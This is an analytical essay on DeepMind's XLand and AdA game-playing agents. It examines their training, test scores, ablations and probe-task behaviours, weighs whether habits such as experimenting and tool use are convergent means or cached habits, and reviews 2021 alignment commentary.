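If the plain reward over six steps is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, the reward for changes is 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. An agent that reaches its goal and stays there receives 1 in total, whereas plain reward would give it 1 at every remaining step. To get more, it has to undo what it did and then do it again. The discount factor also drops to zero after each change, so the agent is trained only to bring about the next change as soon as possible.

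Stooke and colleagues introduced self reward-play to improve participation, the share of tasks in which an agent earns reward on at least one step. It worked, but it also makes the agents' behaviours harder to interpret. DeepMind attributes several habits, including trying things out, to broad training. But the first two generations were rewarded for altering the state of the world, and the third began by imitating the second in exactly the moments when it hadn't yet succeeded. The habit of trying things out might therefore come from that early reward and not from the variety of tasks. However, generations three to five trained on plain reward, under which pointless meddling loses reward whenever it disturbs a goal already achieved. If the habit came from self reward-play, it survived because it was useful or at least did little to reduce reward.

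### A network built for alternatives

The agents' network includes a goal-attention module for goals with several options. Another part of the network turns the stream of images into a memory without using the goal, and the module then uses the goal to select what matters in that memory. It does this separately for the whole goal and for each option, each time estimating the discounted reward the agent would collect by pursuing only that goal or option until the end of the episode. If an option's estimate is higher than the whole goal's, the module passes on that option's internal state, and the agent acts as if the option were its only goal.

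Suppose the goal is "hold the purple cube or stand on the white floor". If the floor is 10 steps away and the cube 60, standing on the floor is worth about 0.99¹⁰/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 90 and holding the cube about 55, so the agent should head for the floor. If a rival blocks the way and the estimated value of standing on the floor falls to 30, the cube becomes the better choice.

The design is based on the theorem that the best achievable value for a goal with alternatives is at least as high as that for any one alternative. This is true because any step that satisfies one alternative also satisfies the whole goal. Extra training terms push the network's value estimates to follow this rule, and the trained agents' estimates did so about 90% of the time.

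This matters for the third behaviour on DeepMind's list, switching between ways to succeed. The network could compare options from the start, though training had to supply accurate estimates. An agent with this module that switches when a better option appears is doing what it was designed to do, so the behaviour is weak evidence that training on many tasks produces flexible agents. The choice still depends on current estimates for the current goal, so it isn't a fixed reflex.

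### Scale and scores

Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps, or roughly 850 years of play at normal speed. At the 50,000 steps per second that Stooke and colleagues report, this would take a little over six weeks. DeepMind counts about 700,000 different games, 4,000 worlds and 3.4 million tasks, so most of the variety was in the games. Each agent's training comes to roughly 65 episodes per task.

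For the main test, a generator much like the one used in training produced 1,678 pairs of a world and a game. Each agent played every pair with each of seven co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. Training excluded the test worlds and the test games, including versions of those games with different colours. The test was zero-shot, but its tasks were new combinations of familiar parts.

| Result on the test tasks | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
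|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| Normalised score, 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Normalised score, median | 79% | 112% |

The median can exceed 100% because test-set scores are measured relative to a fixed group of earlier agents. Participation improved mostly in the generations that trained on self reward-play, and competence improved mostly afterwards, under plain reward.

Stooke and colleagues examined the 5% of tasks in which no agent ever scored. In one, a physics bug had put the object out of reach. All the others required the agent to make another player hold something or stand on a particular floor. The researchers judged these tasks impossible even for a person, and the agents scored in every other test task. This is the basis for the much-quoted result that the agents score in every humanly solvable task.

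The participation result covers only the generated test set, and an agent counts as participating in a task if it is rewarded on just one step out of 900, which may happen by accident. The final agent got some reward in 36 of 42 tasks that people designed by hand. It learned one of the other six after 30 minutes of further training, so at least that one was solvable. Its average score on the hand-made tasks was 585 out of 900, which is at least 65% of the best possible score, because even a perfect player needs time to reach its goal.

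The normalised scores were highest in the harder parts of the test set, such as competitive games and goals with many conditions. This fits how the training tasks changed. From the third generation on, the tasks that passed the screening had stronger opponents, more conflict between the players' goals and fewer goal options, and the agent had to change more of its surroundings before it could earn any reward. This drift happened because easier tasks stopped passing the three screening tests as the agents improved, not because anyone programmed it. Later agents therefore met fewer goals with alternatives to switch between.

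### What happened when parts were missing

Stooke and colleagues ran ablations, removing parts of the training to find out which mattered. The first set covered early training. With dynamic task generation and self reward-play, agents reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. Removing either one lowered participation considerably, as did keeping the normal discount after each change in reward. Agents trained with none of these features learned nothing useful.

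The second set resembled the third generation. Agents trained on plain reward for 20 billion steps, with a self reward-play agent as their teacher for the first 4 billion. The measure was the normalised score at the 10th percentile.

- Replacing population-based training with eight independent agents lowered the best agent's score by about 20%.
- Also replacing the goal-attention network with a simpler one lowered it by about another 30%.
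- Removing only dynamic task generation lowered it by about 65%.

In a last comparison, the fourth generation continued training alongside the fifth. The fifth still overtook it, so starting over with a teacher worked better than continuing to train.

The large effect of dynamic task generation shows that breadth alone is not enough. The agent trained without it drew tasks from the same enormous space, with no filter to discard most of them, and did much worse. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) suggests one reason. When its agents trained on randomly paired levels and tasks, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable, and methods that chose the training problems carefully did far better than random sampling. When the researchers matched tasks to levels so that 83.4% were solvable, random sampling caught up, with a test performance of about 92%. Much of the benefit of choosing tasks may therefore come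 from avoiding impossible ones. XLand probably produces fewer impossible tasks, because its generator can adjust a world so that everything named in a goal is within reach, but a solvable task is still useless to a beginning agent that never solves it.

None of the ablations compares broad training with narrow training, such as training on 700,000 games with training on 700. Stooke and colleagues measured only participation and scores in the ablations, not how often the weaker agents tried things out, used objects as tools or switched between options. An agent that lost 65% of its score could therefore have kept all of these habits, or lost them before its score fell. They also did not follow a line of agents without self reward-play to the end of training to see whether it still experimented.

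The closest test of the value of breadth was an experiment that trained the final agent for another 100 million steps, about half an hour, on each of several hand-made tasks. Agents trained from scratch on the same tasks with the same budget averaged at least 9% of the maximum score, and most earned nothing. The XLand agent reached 39% without further training and 77% with it. Broad training had clearly taught it something that carried over to the new tasks. But it also had about two thousand times as much practice as the agents trained from scratch, and the experiment did not include an agent with that much practice on a few narrow games.

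## XLand: what the agents did in the probe tasks

To see how the agents earned their scores, DeepMind's researchers watched them in probe tasks, which were situations that training could rarely or never produce. The published evidence varies a lot in strength. The evidence for experimenting, tool use and option switching comes mostly from three filmed episodes, which the researchers chose because they were interesting. Stooke and colleagues mention two habits towards other players in single remarks in their paper's introduction, with no data. The researchers reported averages over many episodes only for the experiments with co-players and with changed goals.

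### Rearranging three cubes

In the clip that illustrates experimentation, the agent is in a big open room with three cubes. The black and yellow cubes must both be near the purple one but not near each other, so the solution is a row with purple in the middle. The agent first brings the cubes together. About 10 seconds in, it looks at the result, in which black and yellow are too close, and moves them. It keeps rearranging and looking for a few dozen seconds. At around 50 seconds it happens to reach an arrangement that satisfies the goal, looks at it again, and leaves it alone.

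The puzzle's logic is simple, but a solution is hard to find by chance. Suppose someone drops three cubes, treated as points, at random on a floor 10 metres square. Each outer cube lands within a metre of the purple one about 3% of the time. When both do, they are more than a metre from each other about 41% of the time. A random drop therefore solves the puzzle about once in 2,500 tries. If the outer cubes always land within a metre of the purple one, about two tries in five succeed. By bringing the cubes together first, the agent made each try about a thousand times more likely to succeed, so it wasn't just moving them at random.

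Stooke and colleagues suggest that this behaviour may be a general fallback for when the agent can't see straight away how to meet its goal. It was probably a series of short attempts rather than one long plan, since discounting made a reward 50 seconds away almost worthless.

Self reward-play may well explain why the agent moves the cubes, but it can't explain why the agent stops, because that objective also rewarded agents for breaking up a finished arrangement. The final agent left this one intact, so the later training on plain reward had changed at least when the agent moves objects.

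The most informative part of the clip is when the agent stops, because it does so without seeing its reward. An agent that moved any cubes it found would have carried on and spoiled the result. But the agent's estimate of its future reward stayed low even after it had succeeded, so it may not have been sure that it had. One episode isn't enough to tell whether it recognised the solution or happened to pause at a good moment.

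A task called Stop Rolling gives some support to the more generous reading. The agent has to keep a sphere from touching the bottom of a slope without holding it. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, earning reward while it was briefly in the air. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked its way down. It often trapped the sphere between its body and the wall, then stood still for the rest of the episode, earning reward throughout.

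### Building a ramp

In the tool-use clip, the agent has to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor that has no ramp. It had never faced this in training, because the generator always left a way up. It first moves around the raised block as if looking for a ramp, then starts throwing objects. After about five seconds, a slab lands partly on the upper floor, and the agent uses its freeze gadget to hold the slab in place. A moment later it can see the pyramid beyond the slab, and its estimate of future reward rises sharply. It then walks up the slab to the pyramid.

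Stooke and colleagues suggest two explanations for the throwing. The agent may have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or it may have learned to stir things up when it doesn't know what to do. Neither explanation involves throwing the slab to build a ramp, and the order of events also counts against such a plan. If the agent had frozen the slab in order to climb it, its estimate of future reward should have risen by then, but it rose afterwards. The clip looks more like a lucky throw, after which the agent recognised that there was now a way up. Freezing a slab that might slide could be a habit from other games, since the gadget is also useful for stopping spheres that roll away.

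This reading fits DeepMind's remark that the behaviours often seem accidental but occur consistently. An agent that keeps throwing objects will eventually land one somewhere useful, and the skill lies in noticing this and using it before the slab unfreezes, which takes five seconds. In the announcement, DeepMind also describes agents that used objects to block another player's view or to retrieve other objects, and shows the same agents reaching the pyramid in several ways. This variety is evidence that they had not memorised a single routine for building ramps.

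The clips show that the agents can succeed, but not how often they do. In the list of 42 hand-made tasks, the one that requires using objects to reach a higher floor is marked as a task in which the agent never earned any reward. That task may differ from the one in the clips, or the agent may succeed only occasionally.

The agent with the cubes gathered them because its goal required two pairs of them to be close together. The agent with the slab threw various objects, showed no sign of preferring slabs, and didn't collect any objects for later use. Stooke and colleagues don't report either agent gathering useful objects as a convergent means.

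### Switching between goal options

In the third clip, the goal has three options, each a single condition. Two of them are to put the black pyramid on the orange floor or near the yellow sphere. At the start, the agent can see the pyramid and the floor, but the sphere is behind the agent. It picks up the pyramid and looks for a way to the floor. About 2.5 seconds into the episode, it sees the sphere. The network's estimated value for the sphere option jumps, and the agent takes the pyramid to the sphere instead. It then keeps the pyramid close and both objects in view.

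This behaviour is sensible, but the goal-attention module has such comparisons built in, so training on a few hundred games with two or three options each might have been enough to produce it. Nobody has reported testing this.

Switching options also differs from "keeping options open". An agent that switches between the alternative conditions in its goal takes the best route available at the moment, while an agent that keeps options open gives something up now so that it can reach more outcomes later. In the clip, the pyramid happened to serve two of the three goal options, but the agent didn't need to consider this because it already needed the pyramid for the floor.

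A suitable test would give the agent a choice between two objects, one that serves a single goal option and another, slightly further away, that serves two. The agent would need to be unsure which option will be feasible. If it regularly travelled further to reach the more flexible object, that would be evidence that it values keeping its options open.

### Chasms, several ramps and other failures

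One type of probe does test whether the agents keep their options open, and they did badly on it. In the gap tasks, a chasm separates the agent from the object it has to reach, and an agent that falls in can't get out. The solution is to build a ramp across. The agents fell in, although the list of tasks records some reward in the level with the narrower gap. Stooke and colleagues infer that the agents assume they cannot get trapped, since no training world contained anywhere they could be.

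An agent on the edge of the chasm can still jump in later or do many other things, so staying out is a clear case of a convergent means. The agents behaved as if dropping to a lower level were always harmless, as it had been in training. If broad training had taught them to keep their options open in general, they should have stayed out.

So the agents kept dropping off ledges even where doing so lost them their reward. But this doesn't show that the behaviour was cached, because a planner that wrongly expected to find a way out would also drop into the chasm. An agent might also fail to recognise the chasm.

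Some other failures also mark the limits of what the agents had learned:

- **Several ramps.** When a level required more than one ramp to climb past several inaccessible floors, the agents failed.
- **A target in plain sight.** In one task, the agent can see the cube it needs but can't go straight to it. It never earned any reward there, although it did in a similar task where the target was a floor.
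- **Leading another player.** Three of the six hand-made tasks in which the agent never scored require it to get another player to go somewhere. In one of them, the co-player's policy is simply to follow the agent, so the agent only has to walk to the right floor.

The last failure matters most for the claim that the agents learned to experiment. The agent can't see its co-player's goal, so it would have to move about and watch how the co-player responds, but it doesn't. It tries things out on cubes but not on other players, so its trial and error is less general than the word "experimentation" suggests. This is probably because dynamic task generation discarded tasks in which the agent did no better than a random player, which would have left it with little practice at steering anyone. The agent learned the easier following task with 30 minutes of further training.

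### Seeking out and tagging other players

The two behaviours described in the paper's introduction sound the most like habits. Stooke and colleagues report that the agent seeks out another player to learn about that player's state "irrespective of its goal", and that it tags a player who is holding an object related to the agent's own goal, whatever that player intends to do with the object.

The phrase "its goal" could refer to the agent's goal or the other player's. If the agent looks for other players even when its own goal has nothing to do with them, it may be following a cached habit, though looking could still be useful because another player might take the object the agent needs. If it looks for them whatever their goals are, it's doing the only thing it can, since it doesn't see those goals.

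Tagging may also have been a reasonable response to uncertainty about other players' goals. When a player picks up the yellow sphere that the agent needs, tagging a rival gets the sphere back, but tagging a player who was about to put it where the agent wants it wastes time. If the gain and the loss are about equal and the agent can't tell the two apart, it should tag whenever more than half of such players are rivals. The training tasks became more competitive from the third generation on, so tagging everyone may have been the best policy. It would be a cached habit if the agent kept tagging players whose behaviour made it obvious that they meant to help.

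Agents became more attentive to other players between the fourth and fifth generations. In hide and seek, the fourth-generation seeker stood still once it saw the hider and didn't anticipate that the hider would move out of view, while the fifth-generation seeker followed closely. The fourth-generation hider moved about somewhat at random, while the fifth-generation hider moved away from the seeker, often up a ramp and to the far side of a platform.

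To measure such changes, Stooke and colleagues saved 13 checkpoints of the fifth-generation agent, one every 10 billion training steps, and had each play every other and itself. In hide and seek, each of the 169 pairings played once in each of 1,000 worlds. Later checkpoints were better at both roles, but improvement alternated between the roles, with hiders pulling ahead for a while and then seekers. The checkpoints had never trained against each other, and hide and seek was not in the training set. But training did include games in which one player's goal was to see the other, so much of the skill was familiar. This is good evidence that useful behaviour carries over to a new game, but it doesn't show whether that behaviour is a convergent means.

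### Avoiding conflict

The conflict-avoidance experiment offers the best candidate for a behaviour that became more common without benefiting the agents. One player has to put either the purple or the yellow sphere on the orange floor, and the other has to put the yellow sphere on the grey floor. Each player starts equally far from both spheres and can see all the target floors. The first player's only reason to prefer purple is to stay out of the other's way.

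Later checkpoints playing against copies of themselves avoided conflict by choosing purple more often, but their normalised scores stayed about the same. If avoiding conflict brought no reward, something else would have to explain why it became more common, such as a habit that had been useful elsewhere in XLand.

The behaviour may still have been useful even though the score stayed flat, because the opponent was improving at the same time. An early checkpoint that didn't avoid conflict scored lower and lower against successively later checkpoints. This suggests that fighting over the yellow sphere lowers an agent's score more as the opponent gets better, and that later checkpoints may have kept their scores from falling by avoiding the fight. Co-players also became stronger during training, which would have favoured the same behaviour.

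The design also allows a simpler explanation. Unlike the hide-and-seek experiment, this one used a single world, with 1,000 episodes per pairing, and the contested sphere was always yellow. If the agent had developed a slight preference for purple objects or for one side of the room, the result would look like growing conflict avoidance. Swapping the colours and positions would rule out that explanation.

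Another probe task suggests that the agents have no general preference for avoiding conflict. In this version of rock-paper-scissors, a player earns reward for holding a sphere of one colour unless the opponent holds the same colour or the one that beats it. Purple beats yellow, black beats purple and yellow beats black. The opponent always goes for yellow, so the agent could earn reward undisturbed by picking up the purple sphere. The fifth-generation agent instead stole the yellow sphere and held on to it while the opponent tried to take it back. Neither it nor the fourth-generation agent deliberately looked for the purple sphere.

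### Cooperating in a game of Chicken

DeepMind also tested the agents on an XLand version of Chicken, in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate. The game is designed so that both players get 1 if both cooperate. If only one tries to dominate, that player gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both try, both get 0. DeepMind reported that checkpoints playing against copies of themselves cooperated more as training progressed, but tended to dominate much less trained opponents. Stooke and colleagues' explanation is that cooperation requires both players to be competent.

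The details of the game suggest an even simpler explanation, that learning to cooperate with an equal is just part of playing the game well. An XLand player never earns more than 1 per step, so a payoff of 2 means that the player has two goal options it can satisfy, not that it earns double reward. A player that achieves the cooperative option therefore gives up no reward per step, while two players who both try to dominate earn nothing.

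The conditions also help explain why the agent treats weak opponents differently. The cooperative option requires the *opponent* to see the yellow pyramid, while a dominating option requires the player to see it when the opponent does not. A barely trained opponent probably doesn't keep the pyramid in view, so the dominating options are easier to satisfy against it. Even if this explanation is wrong, the agent's behaviour varies with its opponent, so the result is weak evidence for a fixed cooperative habit.

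### A new goal in the middle of an episode

In training, an agent's goal never changed during an episode. To find out what would happen if it did, Stooke and colleagues took 500 test tasks with one-condition goals and ran them for 1,350 steps, one and a half times the normal length. They changed the agent's goal after 450 steps, and the co-players did nothing throughout. In comparison runs, they also wiped the agent's memory when the goal changed. The agents scored almost exactly the same with and without the wipe.

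This is good evidence that the agents don't keep pursuing a goal after it has been replaced. An agent still pursuing the purple sphere from the first minute should have done worse than one that had forgotten that minute. But this result is probably due in large part to the network's design, which keeps the agent's memory separate from its goal. Stooke and colleagues say this separation is arguably what lets the agent cope with a new goal.

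Remembering the first minute made hardly any difference to the score. An agent that keeps its memory has had a minute to learn where things are, and this knowledge should be useful for almost any second goal, which makes it a convergent means. Perhaps the tasks were so easy that there was little to gain, or the agent had mostly looked at things related to its first goal. The knowledge may also have helped, but some confusion from the change cancelled the benefit. The experiment gives no evidence that the agents had used the first minute to build up knowledge that helped them later.

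### Do the behaviours persist where they are useless?

An agent with a cached behaviour should continue it even when it no longer helps. The probe tasks mostly tested whether useful behaviours would appear in unfamiliar situations, rather than whether behaviours were cached. The closest test of caching is a hand-made task called Stay Where You Spawn, in which the agent earns reward as long as it stays at its starting position. An agent with a strong habit of exploring or moving things would wander off and lose reward. But the published list records only whether the agent ever earned any reward, and even an agent that leaves at once earns some on the first step. The number of steps the agent stayed there would have been much more informative.

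Similar tests would be possible for the other behaviours. All of them would use the existing agents with their weights frozen.

| Behaviour | Published evidence | What would suggest a cached habit |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging objects | One episode in detail | The agent starts with the goal already met and disturbs it |
| Throwing objects to get up to a floor | Several clips, no success rate | The agent throws objects when a ramp is in plain view |
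| Switching goal options | One episode in detail | The agent goes to the yellow sphere when no option mentions it |
| Seeking out other players | A remark | The agent keeps going back to a player that never moves |
| Tagging players who hold a relevant object | A remark | The agent tags a player who is plainly bringing it the object |
| Avoiding conflict | 1,000 episodes per pairing, one world | The agent takes a more distant sphere when the other player is idle |

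The last test would be especially easy to run, and its result would be easy to interpret. Every 10 extra steps to the uncontested sphere reduces the agent's discounted reward by about 10%. If the later checkpoints took the longer route when nobody was competing for the nearer sphere, and did so whichever colour was nearer, they would be losing reward for no benefit. The experimenters would still have to check that the agent could see that the other player was idle.

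The evidence from XLand so far strongly supports the claim that broadly trained agents carry behaviours over to new tasks. It gives much less support to the claim that these behaviours are convergent means, and the agents' behaviour at the chasm is evidence against that claim in the case of keeping options open. It provides almost no evidence about caching, because the one behaviour that clearly persisted when it harmed the agents, dropping into places below, could equally come from a wrong expectation.

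### What alignment commentators made of it in 2021

The strongest reaction came from Kokotajlo, who posted DeepMind's announcement on the forum LessWrong. After reading the paper, he concluded that its details supported its title. He compared the agents to GPT-1, the first and smallest of OpenAI's GPT language models, and thought two more papers and a lot more computing power might lead to an equivalent of GPT-3 for agents that pursue goals. He found this scary. But he accepted that the agents didn't seem exactly smart and appeared to follow fairly simple general strategies.

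In *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* (2021), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn called the generality unprecedented for reinforcement learning, as far as they knew, and expected further progress from scaling up the same methods. But they pointed out that an agent with model-free training can seem to anticipate an opponent's move merely because it has met many similar situations. They warned that the goals in DeepMind's video are not typical of those in training, since people wrote them to be easy to understand. In a reply to a reader, they added that the handling of "or" is built deep into the network, so it is easy to overestimate what the agents had learned about their goals.

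In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah worried that his readers would overestimate the result and conclude that agents could now do "general planning", though he thought the same techniques could produce economically useful agents in broader and more realistic domains. The probe tasks mostly support his rule of thumb that agents cope only with the kinds of variation they met in training. The agents had never met a trap, and they fell into the chasms. They had also never met a floor with no way up, but they sometimes reached it when they needed one ramp, though not when they needed several.

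Zach, who summarised the paper for the newsletter, found the experimentation the most interesting part and hoped for more research on how attention mechanisms encourage it. Readers of Kokotajlo's post disagreed about how impressive the experimentation was. One pointed out that in some tasks the agent seemed to try vaguely relevant things at random until something worked. This reader thought the agent could recognise success, which is relatively easy, but was less able to plan an efficient way to reach it. Another thought that even trying things at random was hard to learn, because the agent has to apply the strategy to the right objects, use it only when it has no better idea, and stop as soon as it works. The episode with the three cubes is evidence that the agent chose the right objects, and weaker evidence that it stopped when the strategy worked. None of the published probes tested whether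 the agent avoids the strategy when it has a better idea.

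## AdA and hide and seek: similar behaviours in two other game worlds

The evidence that XLand's agents try things out comes mostly from one filmed episode. Two other projects give more evidence about where such behaviours come from. AdA, a later DeepMind agent, often can't earn any reward until it has learned by trial and error how its world works, and its developers measured how well it does this on a thousand tasks. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned to build shelters and to lock away objects that their opponents could use, although they had played only one game.

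### Hidden rules and repeated attempts

Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, in XLand 2.0, which keeps XLand's walled worlds and coloured objects and adds production rules. Each rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and a list of new objects. When the condition is met, the objects in it disappear and the new ones appear. The designers can show a rule to the agent, hide part of it, or hide everything except the fact that it exists.

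To make a single-player task, a program picks a goal and then adds a chain of one to four rules that lead to the objects the goal requires. It also adds up to 10 distractor objects and some dead-end rules. Dead-end rules use up objects and produce nothing useful, so triggering one can make the task unsolvable. Bauer and colleagues included them so that agents would not trigger every rule they could.

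Goals are simpler than in the original XLand. Each is a single condition, such as holding a black cube, or its negation. Most of the variety is therefore in how the world works. Together, the rules and goals allow more than 10⁴⁰ tasks.

AdA gets several trials at each task. In training it gets one to six, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. After each trial the world returns to its starting state, except for the direction the agent faces. The agent keeps its memory between trials. This is meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to get better from one trial to the next. AdA's weights don't change during a test, so it can improve only by using what it remembers. Unlike the 2021 agents, it sees its own reward, so it can tell when it has succeeded.

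AdA also helps to settle whether self reward-play taught the original XLand agents to experiment. AdA never had such a reward. Its teacher, a smaller network that AdA partly imitated for its first 4 billion steps, also learned from scratch on the ordinary goal reward. An agent can therefore learn to experiment without self reward-play.

### Wrong Pair Disappears

One of the hand-made probe tasks shows why experimenting is useful. In Wrong Pair Disappears, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One hidden rule turns a pair of objects into the black cube, and the other makes a different pair vanish. The pairs share one object, so a player who triggers the wrong rule loses an object it needs to make the cube.

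Suppose the world holds only the three objects in these rules. Call them the base, the partner and the spoiler. The base and the partner make the cube, while the base and the spoiler destroy each other. A player who doesn't know which is which brings two objects together at random:

- A third of the time it picks the base and the partner, and succeeds.
- A third of the time it picks the base and the spoiler, and reaches a dead end.
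- A third of the time it picks the partner and the spoiler, and nothing happens. The remaining object must then be the base, but the player still has to guess which of the other two to bring to it.

The chance of success is 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2, and no strategy does better in a single trial. But a player that fails learns that the object left over is the partner. In the next trial it can bring the partner to one of the other two objects and, if nothing happens, to the other one, so it always succeeds if it has enough time. A player with no memory succeeds half the time in every trial.

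Bauer and colleagues illustrate an episode in which AdA reaches a dead end in the first trial and scores 0. In the second trial, after 20 seconds of experience, it finds the solution and scores 13. In the third it collects the right objects more efficiently and scores 16. The average score on this task rises with the number of trials, and by the eighth trial it is close to the score of a copy of AdA that had extra training on the probe tasks. Bauer and colleagues saw the same sequence of exploring, succeeding and refining in many other probe tasks.

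An agent could also do fairly well without using its memory, by trying every combination again in each trial. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), which introduced the two-dimensional imitation of XLand, limits the number of steps to prevent this. The default limit is three times the area of the grid, or 243 steps on a nine-by-nine grid. AdA's short trials have a similar effect, because an agent earns no reward while it searches.

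### Scores on a thousand tasks

The main test used 1,000 generated tasks whose worlds and combinations of goal and rules were not in AdA's training set. Bauer and colleagues divided AdA's reward in the last trial by the reward of a copy that had trained on the test tasks, so a score of 1 is roughly the best possible.

| Result on the test tasks | First trial | 13th trial |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with a score above 0.8 | 40% | 72% |
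| Score reached or beaten in 80% of tasks (20th percentile) | 0.04 | 0.61 |

AdA earned some reward on the first trial in 88% of tasks, and its score improved with more trials in over 80% of them. It did as well on the first trial as a similar agent trained only on single trials, so learning to use later trials had not made its first trial worse.

These are much better data than a few clips, but rising scores alone don't prove that AdA experiments with the rules. Each trial starts from the same state, so an agent that only remembered where things were would also improve. The longer version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes all 30 single-player probe tasks. Five of them have no production rules, and the player only has to find an object and remember the way. The published averages don't separate learning the rules from learning the layout.

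Bauer and colleagues also compared AdA with 100 people on the 30 probe tasks. Each person first completed 23 practice tasks, then attempted each probe task once, with one, two, three, five or eight trials. About 19 people attempted each combination of task and number of trials. Both AdA and the people improved with more trials. When the researchers rescaled each group's scores between its own lowest and highest, AdA's curve lay above the human one. So AdA approached its own best score at least as quickly as people approached theirs, though the rescaled curves don't show which was more skilled. Some of the people also experienced network lag.

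AdA never trained on the probe tasks, but Bauer and colleagues chose its training settings based on how well agents adapted to those tasks, so they were also not an entirely fresh test.

One of AdA's failures concerns tool use. In the probe task Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the player has to push them with a third object. People managed this, but AdA failed even after a human expert demonstrated it. XLand's training tasks extremely rarely involve such situations, so AdA had learned to combine objects, as its training required, but not to use one object to move another.

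### When AdA stops experimenting

If AdA had a cached habit of trying combinations, it would keep trying them even when it already knew the answer. An experiment with demonstrations comes close to testing this. In the first trial, an agent with extra training on the probe tasks controlled AdA's body while AdA received the usual observations. AdA then played the remaining trials by itself.

In one of these tasks, the player has to bring together two objects of matching colour. Without a demonstration, AdA tried different objects to find the right rule. After a demonstration, it triggered the right rule immediately and got a perfect score. This is good evidence that AdA experiments because it lacks information, and stops once it has it. In tasks that needed three or more rules, AdA tended to remember only some of them and kept exploring, which fits this explanation because it still lacked information.

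The matching-colours task is one of four that look the same at the start, with the same world, goal and number of hidden rules. In another, the player has to trigger all three rules, and in a third task, two of the three rules are dead ends. No fixed routine can solve all four, so the player has to infer from its results which task it is in.

AdA kept some habits even when they were unhelpful. Two probe tasks use the same world, with a black cube on the left and a yellow cube on the right, and differ only in which cube the player has to find. When the goal was the yellow cube, AdA tended to go to the black one, which was a dead end. Bauer and colleagues suggest that it had learned a preference either for black cubes or for the left. A single demonstration corrected this. This is a stored behaviour that reduced AdA's reward, but it is not a convergent means, because neither preference helps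 with most goals.

Another result suggests that AdA doesn't calculate how much it would gain from an experiment. An agent with eight trials should sometimes give up reward in the first to learn something it can use in the other seven, while an agent with only one trial has no reason to. AdA sees how many trials remain, yet its first-trial scores were almost identical whether it had one trial or eight. Bauer and colleagues say that this may be the best policy for their tasks. In a task like Wrong Pair Disappears, learning doesn't conflict with earning reward, because trying combinations is the only way to earn anything. The similar scores may also be a result of the training, which counted rewards from every trial but gave less weight to later ones.

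The demonstrations and first-trial scores fit a simple rule of trying combinations until something works, then repeating what worked. The rule could be stored in the weights, but how the agent uses it depends on what it has just found out. This would be task inference, but less flexible than weighing up each experiment.

Two other probe tasks would be good tests of how far the rule goes. In Don't Act, the player earns reward from the start and permanently loses it by touching either of the two objects in the world. In Don't Peek, the player destroys any object it looks at, so the best policy is to stare at the sky. Looking around is a very general way to get information, but here it only does harm. If AdA's score started low and rose quickly, that would suggest a habit that experience can override, while a score that stayed low would suggest a cached one. AdA would also have a helpful clue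 in both tasks, since it can see that it is already earning reward. Bauer and colleagues plot results for every probe task but don't discuss these two.

### Do resets make dead ends cheap?

Unlike the original XLand agents, which had never encountered a trap, AdA trained on many tasks with dead ends, so it had a reason to learn caution. But the world resets after each trial, restoring everything the agent has destroyed. Because mistakes don't last beyond a trial, training might not teach the agent to avoid them.

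The discount factor makes the answer less obvious. AdA acts 7.5 times a second, so a 20-second trial lasts 150 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a steady reward across many trials, the first trial makes up 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 78%, of the total discounted reward. An agent that reaches a dead end at the start of the trial can therefore lose up to 78% of its expected discounted reward, compared with 100% if the world never reset. The difference is much larger near the end of the trial. With 20 steps left, the loss is at most 18%.

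So resets remove only a little of the reason to be careful early in a trial, but most of it later on. An ideal agent would save its riskiest experiments for the last few seconds, when it has little reward left to lose and can use what it learns in the next trial. Training under these conditions would teach an agent when to take risks, rather than to avoid irreversible steps in general. Nobody has reported whether AdA times its experiments this way.

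Caution also helps only if there is a safer way to learn the same thing. The three-object version of Wrong Pair Disappears has no safer way, so a player who refuses to risk a dead end gets no reward. A better test would offer two ways to learn a rule, one of which uses up an object that the player needs. Researchers could also train agents in a version of XLand 2.0 where destroyed objects stay destroyed in later trials. Dead ends are still common in this family of tasks. *ARM-FM* (2025), for example, uses an XLand-MiniGrid task in which a distractor object can make the goal unreachable, and the agent doesn't know the rules.

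### What the variety of AdA's tasks contributed

Bauer and colleagues ran an experiment with AdA that is the closest thing in the XLand projects to a controlled test of breadth. They trained some agents on a pool of 200 million tasks, made from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, and others on a pool of 25 billion, made from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. The networks, the teacher and the 25 billion steps of training were the same. Agents trained on the larger pool had higher test scores, and the gap was wider for a larger network. Bauer and colleagues think large networks are more likely to overfit to a small pool, learning its particular tasks instead of skills that carry over.

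Neither group of agents can have trained on most of its pool. Each task that passed the screening was used for at least 30 trials of at least 75 steps, so 25 billion steps cover at most about 11 million tasks. The agents trained on the larger pool saw a larger number of different games and worlds, and repeated each one fewer times.

The experiment shows that breadth improves scores, but not that it makes agents experiment, because the same generator produced both pools, and both were full of hidden rules, dead ends and repeated trials. In another experiment, agents that trained only on the smaller pool learned to keep improving for more than half an hour. To find out whether breadth causes experimenting, researchers would have to compare agents trained on a few hidden-rule games with agents trained on many.

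The other experiments varied different parts of the training:

- **Choice of tasks.** Bauer and colleagues compared random sampling with two ways of selecting tasks. One is a version of dynamic task generation. The other keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks in which AdA's predictions of its reward in the last trial are furthest off. Both did far better than random sampling. The archive did best, especially with many trials.
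- **Complexity of the worlds.** In an empty room with 5,000 starting arrangements of objects, making the network larger began to lower its score beyond 42 million parameters in its memory module. With 4,000 different worlds, scores kept rising up to 75 million, the largest size tested. But the agents in the empty room had learned from a different teacher, which came from a long line of earlier XLand agents, so the worlds may not explain the whole difference.
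- **Type of memory.** A standard recurrent network, which has to squeeze its past into a single running summary, didn't learn to adapt. A network that could look back at stored moments did, on the same tasks.
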